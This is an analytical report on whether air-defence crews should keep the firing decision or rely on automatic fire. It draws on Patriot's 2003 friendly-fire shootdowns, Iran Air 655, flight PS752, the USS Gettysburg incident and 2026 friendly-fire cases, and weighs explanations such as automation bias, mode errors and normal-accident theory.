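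### Salvos in the 2026 Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought much larger numbers. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day and said it had intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea. It also detected 209 drones and intercepted 195. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones across the region, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

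A daily total of missiles is a poor measure of the pressure on a crew, which depends on how close together the missiles arrive. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 137 missiles would come more than ten minutes apart, and a crew that needed 20 seconds for each could approve every shot. Salvos overwhelm people. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* reports that Iran regularly fired 40 to 50 ballistic missiles at a time in its twelve-day war with Israel in 2025. In 2026 Iran seems to have managed salvos of ten or more only occasionally. At 20 seconds each, a single crew would need more than 13 minutes to take 40 missiles in turn. In reality several batteries share such a salvo, and some crews will have used an automatic mode, so a count of interceptions doesn't show how many shots a person approved.

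Iran also attacked warships. According to CENTCOM (2026), Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May, and US forces intercepted the attacks. Arab Times (2026) reported that Iran's army claimed to have fired eight cruise missiles and 24 explosive drones and to have scored several hits. If those figures are right, each destroyer faced about eleven weapons. If all eleven came at once, a crew with our 20-second routine would need 220 seconds, more than three times what it has against subsonic missiles. But US officials described a fight lasting several hours, in which the ships used their large guns and close-in guns, sailors on deck fired at the boats, and helicopters joined in. That means many people were making firing decisions at once, and they had hours to make them.

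In September Iran again fired ballistic missiles at American warships. The US command said that a carrier and a destroyer had "successfully evaded" the first attacks (Ben Ari (2026), *US hits 3 Iranian tankers after IRGC fires missiles at Navy warships*). It used similar words after further attacks a few days later, although Iran claimed to have damaged two Aegis destroyers (Naval Today (2026), *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*). The word "evaded" leaves it unclear whether the crews shot anything down, and so whether they had to decide whether to fire.

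### Buying time without a handover

A taller mast adds little warning time. By the horizon formula, raising the radar from 16 to 25 metres extends its horizon by about 4 km, which gives the crew 14 more seconds against the subsonic missile and 4 against the supersonic one. For a radar on an aircraft at 6,400 metres, the horizon for the same low missile is nearly 340 km away. Reflections from the waves and the radar's own power may limit the range in practice, but even half that distance would give almost ten minutes' warning of the subsonic missile and nearly three of the supersonic one. The ship may still have to wait until the missile crosses the ship's horizon before it can guide an interceptor, but the crew can decide before then.

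Intelligence can provide warning before a launch. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded a carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that a Houthi reconnaissance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. Cooper said that sailors on the destroyer USS Stockdale used analysis from a naval base to adjust their radar at least three times in the six to nine hours before an attack (Defense One (2025)). This preparation reduces the time a crew needs for each target, because a crew that knows what to look for has less to work out when the target appears.

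More defenders help when there are too many targets. When two destroyers came under attack in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 May 2026, other air defence forces helped stop the missiles and drones, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). But the defenders have to coordinate. Phillips warned that when several ships fire at the same target, they waste ammunition and the group can handle fewer targets.

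Defenders can also reduce the number of missiles that arrive. JINSA's *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (2026) identifies Iran's launchers as a bottleneck and argues that destroying them reduces the size and pace of Iran's salvos. The UAE's daily count of ballistic missiles fell from 137 on the first day of the war to 10 on 17 March, though Binnie notes that it had been roughly steady since the third day. Strikes on launchers are only one possible reason for the drop.

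Phillips described an outer zone, 100 to 300 nautical miles from the fleet, where fighters attack the enemy before the ships' missiles can reach it. If fighters shot down three of the six missiles in the strait, the captain's crew could handle the other three by hand. But the fighters then have to fly back to their carrier, and each one is another track the ships must not shoot at.

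## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets returning from missions, killing three people. Both times the soldiers believed a missile was incoming. In the first case the crew decided to fire. In the second the system probably fired by itself, after an officer gave an order that he meant only as preparation.

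### The Tornado

The first jet shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado, flying second in a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

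The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, appear on its screen. The missile seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and launched. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

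The Patriot computer misclassified a Tornado starting its descent as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too loose. It identified these missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, using criteria that covered the many types available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A reply to the encrypted IFF challenge, called Mode 4, would have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen did not know their IFF had failed, so they could not follow the procedures for flying home with a broken one. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted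 code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at the battery. Loading them would have given the battery's crew a second check, although it might not have helped if the power failure had shut down the transponder completely.

The crew was also isolated, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, adds that the other Tornado had a working IFF. A crew with the full picture might have seen that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft, on a route the coalition had set for returning jets.

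The crew had about one minute to decide, roughly as long as a ship's crew has against the subsonic missile in the earlier calculation. The Patriot crew would have done better to use more of that minute because, according to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army's training stressed speed and trust in the system. It taught the crew how to recognise generic threats but taught them much less about false alarms. Waiting was a risk for soldiers who thought a missile was about to hit them, and they had not learned in training that the risk might be worth taking.

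American and British officials emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the self-defence rules had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF transponder.

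### The F-16

A day or two after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which hit the radar and hurt nobody.

The Air Force said the pilot did not know whose radar it was. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, says pilots had become frightened of the Patriots. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some had to manoeuvre violently and call a radar plane to get the battery to stop. One F-16 pilot said afterwards that there was now "one radar they can't target us with any more".

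StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. That would explain why nobody was hurt, but better-documented accounts do not mention it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put launchers on standby to keep them from firing automatically. Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 over Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile.

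The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what followed. The battalion's command centre also recorded a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the same track and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made the soldiers at all three places more confident.

The batteries' matching reports of a missile were weak evidence if one fault had produced them all. Hawley, who led the Army's study of the human errors in these shootdowns, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together were picking up one another's signals. If so, placing the batteries so close together both created the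 false missile track and made it look confirmed.

At the command centre, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Psychologists call this a mode error, which means taking an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

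Two PAC-3 interceptors launched. A PAC-3 switches on its own radar near the target and destroys it by direct collision. Hawley believes that the interceptors searched for a ballistic missile, found none and steered into White's jet, which happened to be nearby. Postol noticed that they had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, and thought their homing was faulty.

Central Command, by contrast, said that the operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. The difference affects the remedy because, if the track was false and the jet was elsewhere, even a perfect IFF system might not have helped. There would have been no aircraft to identify where the soldiers thought they were shooting.

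Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, based his account of the shootdown on unnamed Army sources. He was a television reporter who had been embedded earlier in the war with the battalion that shot down White. His sources told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The operators could have opened a page of data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were already leaving the launcher.

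A crew about 100 miles to the south had slightly more time. It saw the system reclassify White's wingman from an unknown track to a ballistic missile, and received an order to launch. Its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman got home. The next day, Riggs's sources said, the battery that had killed White was cut off from its command centre when its screen showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, so they held fire. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, soldiers with the same equipment could avoid the error when they had a little time or a reason to doubt the display.

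### Which mode were the batteries in?

The evidence suggests that a person decided to fire on the Tornado. The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile and that a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) states that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, which required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the wrong identification.

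Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ. Hawley and Riggs's sources both describe an automatic launch. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Central Command's wording was less definite. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's repost of a December 2004 news story, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors "were launched". This wording fits Hawley's account, in which an order to get ready led to a shot. Soldiers had also violated the procedures for reaching launch status.

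But a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The quotation comes from Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Larry Lewis, who wrote the report, had briefed the Pentagon's own inquiry into Patriot, so his version deserves weight. He may be counting the order to ready the launchers as approval. The battalion's data recorders could have settled the question, but Riggs found that none were working.

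| Incident | What the Patriot crew believed | Mode | What led to the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 23 March | An anti-radiation missile was attacking the battery | Semi-automatic, according to Scharre | The crew decided to launch |
| F-16, 24 or 25 March | Not reported | Automatic, according to StrategyPage alone | The F-16 pilot fired, and the battery did not |
| F/A-18, 2 April | A ballistic missile was about to hit the battery | Automatic for ballistic missiles, according to Hawley and Riggs | An order to ready the launchers, or an operator's approval, according to Lewis |

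If Hawley is right, the shootdowns show two separate dangers, that a person may approve a shot without really checking it and that a person may set off automatic fire by accident. If Lewis is right, both cases show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, and we can learn little about automatic fire from either. On either account, a rule requiring human approval gave the Tornado's crew little protection, because the soldier who approved the shot had hardly any information except the computer's label.

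### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth.

American units had 11 engagements, including the two shootdowns. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley calculates that 18 percent were fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. That count includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of Patriot's own shots.

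The rate is much lower when measured against flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. That figure helps a pilot judge the risk of flying, but a soldier about to fire would care more about the 18 percent.

The Defense Science Board estimated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. With about 60 Patriot batteries in the field, it estimated that there were millions of chances for a battery to mistake a friendly aircraft for something else.

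A made-up error rate shows why this ratio is dangerous. If the system wrongly labeled one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce 41 false missiles over the war alongside the nine real ones, so 82 percent of the missile symbols would be false. Even at one error in 10,000 flights, about three symbols in ten would be false. The same system would deserve far more trust if it faced hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, which is closer to what the Army had prepared its crews for. The real situation in Iraq was probably worse than this, because Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, many of which corresponded to no aircraft.

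Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. An order never to shoot at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because both crews thought they were firing at missiles.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
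- Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share what they saw, so that a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board's public summary does not describe the display faults. Riggs's account suggests one of them: the main screen showed the alarming symbol, but an operator had to open another page to see the speed that might have contradicted it.

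### Warnings before the war

Some of these problems had appeared before the invasion. In February 2003, Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait when soldiers in its operations centre saw what looked like an incoming missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines, although sharing this information could have reduced the problem. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

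*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Officials set the requirements at the start, and the contractor does not hear from the soldiers who will use the system until it is nearly finished. Hawley makes the same complaint. This helps explain why known faults survived for so long, but not why the warning from Jordan never reached the other crews. That was a communication failure within the Army, which better software would not have fixed.

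Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army also gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised the emphasis on rote drills and what it called "blind faith in technology". The board thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Hawley described the dangers of relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him he had predicted everything that happened. This prediction supports Hawley's view more strongly than any explanation after the event could, although he admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors will occur than when or how often.

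### The reprimand and the loss of authority

The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it held that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board's judgement relied on hindsight. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

The timing supports him. White's father told reporters that his son had seen the interceptors launch and that they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. If so, the officer had hardly longer than that to realise that his order had caused a launch, recognise that the missile on the screen was false, and give the command to abort. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation seems not to have been followed.

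The Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, took a more drastic step after the second shootdown and barred them from firing at anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but Hawley writes that it in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to ask. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. If there had been, the troops below might have had no defence.

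### Later remedies

Engineers eventually replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but crews no longer depend on an order that can mean both "get ready" and "fire".

The Army also changed which targets the system may engage automatically. Brookings reports that, 17 years after the Tornado's loss, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used automatic. The change is sensible, but it protects an aircraft only if the system first recognises it as one, and in 2003 Patriots shot down friendly jets that the system had labelled as ballistic or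 anti-radiation missiles.

Training improved less than the equipment. Instructors taught operators to question the system and began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training. Hawley's team tested a course built around difficult cases and expert instructors, with good results. Units could then get extra training equipment, but the teaching method, which the team considered more important, received little follow-up. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded from a later trial that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

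In 2017 Hawley still thought that training was too short and that soldiers left their posts before they became proficient. Operational tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. Nobody died in these tests, but they suggest that the remedies had not yet fixed the underlying weakness.

There is little public evidence on whether that has changed since. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024. The communications problem, at least, seems to have persisted among allies. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary on the 2026 war with Iran, argues that each partner's defences worked from a separate picture of the sky, and that this made misidentification likely. The Defense Science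 Board had described much the same problem within America's own forces 21 years earlier.

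## Do crews that keep the firing decision make fewer mistakes?

Crews that keep the firing decision still make serious mistakes, and there is too little public evidence to tell whether they make fewer. People decided to fire the missiles that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and an American jet in 2024. A pilot probably also shot down three American jets over Kuwait in 2026. In 1988 the ship's computer had the right information, but the crew misread it. In 2020 and 2024 faulty equipment misled the crews, and it could have misled an automatic system too.

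### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

The Navy's inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, concluded that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

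In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives two possible reasons for that error. One is that the Aegis display did not show how fast a track's altitude was changing. Sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, and may have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude.

The other involves track numbers. The Vincennes crew knew the airliner as track 4474. A Navy captain, Kristen Dotterway, later worked out that Aegis may have switched the airliner to a number entered by a nearby ship, USS Sides, and given 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A sailor who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about the American aircraft, which really was descending, instead of the airliner.

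Investigators also blamed "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to misread evidence so that it fits an expected event. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark a year earlier. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations could be true, because a sailor who expects an attack has less reason to recheck a reading that seems to confirm it.

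### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. According to the Iranian commander responsible for the unit, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

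Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They found that the crew had not properly realigned its mobile launcher after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was not allowed to fire without an order, but he did so less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

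This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian government review team called the account misleading and superficial, although it found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. If the account is right, the rules required human approval at two levels, and the operator skipped one because he thought there was no time.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. On the night of 21 December 2024, the group carried out its first strikes on Yemen and then spent hours fighting off Houthi drones and cruise missiles. As the carrier's jets came back to land, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each, about a minute apart.

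The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who did not know that the ship's IFF was failing took over the watch when the jets were already returning. TWZ adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

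The sailors on duty believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. They labelled the two jets "unknown". They were wrong about the equipment, and that mattered a great deal. If a friendly jet answers a working IFF system 99 times in 100 and a missile never answers, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. But if the ship's IFF is broken, it gets no reply from either, so silence doesn't help the crew tell them apart.

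The first jet's two airmen ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The airmen said they watched it fly past and hit the water, which conflicts with AP's report that the ship had stopped it.

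Investigators held that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The admiral and his staff could overrule the cruiser at any time, so they were on the loop, much like a crew supervising automatic fire. But they had only about a minute between the two shots, and their battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Their veto failed even though they were supervising a human crew.

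The investigators called the decision by the Gettysburg's captain "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ, which quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable", also quotes their finding that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The investigators also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group.

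Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account before the Navy released its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that one sailor received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier radioed that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough. Eyer doesn't name his sources. If they were right, at least three people had correctly identified the jet, but none of them got that information to the captain.

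### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On the second day of the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defenses had fired by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones.

Many people took this to mean a ground-based missile battery. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame, and treated the case as a warning about AI weapons. The Wall Street Journal had by then published a different explanation. Three people familiar with initial reports told the newspaper that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according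 to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026).

The physical evidence favours the explanation that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missile. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that one F-15E was flying straight and level when a fairly small explosion hit it. That suggests a heat-seeking missile, because these have small warheads and the F-15E has no sensor to detect them. A video that appeared later seems to show the two types of aircraft close together, but nobody has confirmed that it is genuine.

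If a pilot did fire at such close range, the mistake is hard to understand. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) quotes a former F/A-18 pilot who said that a controller on the ground might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". He found even this barely plausible, and thought a pilot might launch one missile by accident, but not three. Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye if other methods fail, but pilots can still misidentify what they see. In 1994 two American fighter pilots visually checked two US Army helicopters over Iraq and still shot them down, killing 26 people.

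Nobody has published how much time the Kuwaiti pilot had, what his instruments showed or whether the F-15Es responded to IFF. In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid had caused the confusion, and Binnie noted that the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. No final finding seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cites only the original American statement.

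There was another apparent case later in the same war. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). It is not clear whether anything hit the jet.

### Would an automatic rule have held fire?

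Scharre has argued that well-written automatic rules would have spared Iran Air 655, and the Aegis data support him. A computer applying a doctrine statement would have used the altitude that the system had recorded correctly, without mistaking range for altitude. A change of track number would not have caused an error either, because the computer reads the data attached to a track directly, and nobody has to request it by number.

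The invented rule for cruise missiles described earlier would have excluded the airliner, which was far above 1,000 feet. But the captain was worried about a fighter, and fighters can attack from much higher. A rule for fighters might allow firing only if the aircraft is descending and sends no civilian IFF reply. The airliner met neither condition, but an Iranian fighter that climbed and sent a civilian code would also have been excluded. The rule therefore protects airliners only if the captain accepts the risk from a fighter that imitates one.

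Automatic identification could also have gone wrong. The Fogarty report describes how a sailor linked the airliner to a military IFF code, probably because the equipment was still interrogating aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. An identification rule that accepted this code could have labelled the airliner hostile before any firing rule applied.

| Target | Correct data that a rule could have used | Faulty or missing data | Would a good rule have held fire? |
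|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Climbing, civilian IFF reply | A military IFF code from another aircraft | Probably |
| Flight 752 | Climbing, at an airliner's speed | Direction wrong by more than 100 degrees | Only if it relied on height and speed more than on direction |
| The Gettysburg's two F/A-18s | The low speed of a jet coming in to land | IFF replies and Link 16 positions | Unclear, because the crew also needed to stop slow drones |

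The misalignment of the launcher near Tehran falsified the target's direction but not its height or speed. Either the operator or an automatic rule could have used those to recognise an airliner. A rule that fired at anything approaching the city from the expected direction of attack would have made the same mistake as the operator, and made it sooner.

The Gettysburg's missile system had an automatic check that was supposed to prevent this accident. Eyer writes that the system challenges every target by IFF before launch and will not fire if it gets a valid friendly reply, but that replies sometimes got stuck in the software, so this safeguard failed too. The IFF software faults on other ships make his explanation more credible. An automatic firing system would have had the same gap in its data, while the sailors at least had other sources, including the radio and each other.

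Scharre's claim therefore holds for accidents in which the data are right and people misread them. It also assumes that the rule is good. Patriot was following a written rule too, and that rule's loose criteria led it to mistake the Tornado for a missile.

### Three explanations for such accidents

In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex (their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee) and tightly coupled (one failure quickly causes the next). The people in charge of such systems also face contradictory demands, because fast-spreading failures call for central control, while unexpected ones call for people on the spot who can improvise. The track number that may have moved from the airliner to a landing jet is an example of an unforeseen interaction.

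Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to groups that run dangerous technology with few accidents because they defer to experienced operators, learn from failures and let authority shift to whoever knows most. American aircraft carriers are a standard example, so the Gettysburg case is awkward for these researchers because it happened in a carrier strike group. But many of the military operations they studied took place outside combat, where crews did not have to weigh safety against the need to shoot quickly. The Navy's findings about training and weak backup also fit their theory closely, since they would expect accidents when crews lack good training and backup.

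Ding thinks that both groups look too late in the process. As with Patriot, he blames contractors' late contact with the software's users, because by the time crews report a confusing display or a hidden fault, it is too expensive to fix. His best evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. In the 1970s Jaffe argued so hard for a display of altitude change that he screamed at his boss. He recalled that the Navy's reviewers would come for a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe identified the missing information years before anyone aboard the Vincennes needed it, so he was not relying on hindsight. The Fogarty report never mentions RCA, though it refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times.

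Ding's explanation doesn't account for why the accidents happened on these ships and not others. Design flaws can raise the risk on every ship, but other Aegis crews used the same type of display without shooting down an airliner. More than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, and the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg. The Gettysburg's lack of practice with its group is a plausible reason for its accident, and so is bad luck. For the Vincennes, Ding cites a Newsweek report that the officer directing its weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. He replies that even an excellent crew could have struggled with that display in combat, which may be true but is hard to test.

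These theories give different reasons to keep or give up the firing decision. If Perrow is right, requiring human approval helps partly because it adds a pause that can stop one failure from causing the next. According to the high-reliability researchers, its value depends on the crew's experience and on whether junior sailors dare to object. If Ding is right, keeping the decision does little to protect a crew from bad software, because the software that would control automatic fire also supplies the information the crew relies on. The Gettysburg case offers some support for all three theories, but the published evidence on Kuwait is too limited to favour any of them.

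### Why nobody can calculate the error rates

There have been too few engagements to compare the share of wrong decisions under human control and under automatic fire in similar conditions. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were mistakes, which gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate of about 2 to 52 percent. Experts also disagree about how the second mistaken shot came about, so the two mistakes can't be divided neatly between the modes. To show with 95 percent confidence that either mode goes wrong in fewer than one shot in 100, a force would need about 300 shots in a row in that mode without a mistake.

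The Navy's record does not show that its preference for human decisions prevents mistakes. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in 14 months, according to Air Force Times. One friendly jet lost in those attacks looks much better than the batteries' two in 11 engagements, but attacks and engagements are different counts. The ships and batteries also faced different weapons, with different numbers of friendly aircraft nearby, and the Navy has not published which mode its crews used for each shot.

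Crews also choose the mode to suit the target, and they usually keep the firing decision when the target is an aircraft. People therefore handle most of the cases involving airliners and friendly jets, so they could account for most mistaken shootdowns even if they judged better than the machine.

Correct decisions to hold fire are rarely recorded. The Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not shoot at it, but this decision is public only because the Navy was investigating the other two. A full count would also have to include the opposite error, in which a crew holds fire and a missile hits the ship, as happened on USS Stark.

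Simulators could provide better evidence, because researchers could present the same tracks to crews in both modes. The tests would have to be realistic. In 1988 government auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the test threats.

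## Why does automation surprise the people who remain in charge?

Automation surprises people when they misunderstand what it is set to do and don't find out until it acts. Most of the research comes from airliner cockpits, where pilots supervise an autopilot much as an air defence crew supervises automatic fire. In simulators, even experienced pilots often misjudged what their autopilot was doing. These experiments did not involve weapons, so applying their results to automatic fire takes some inference.

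### How a surprise develops

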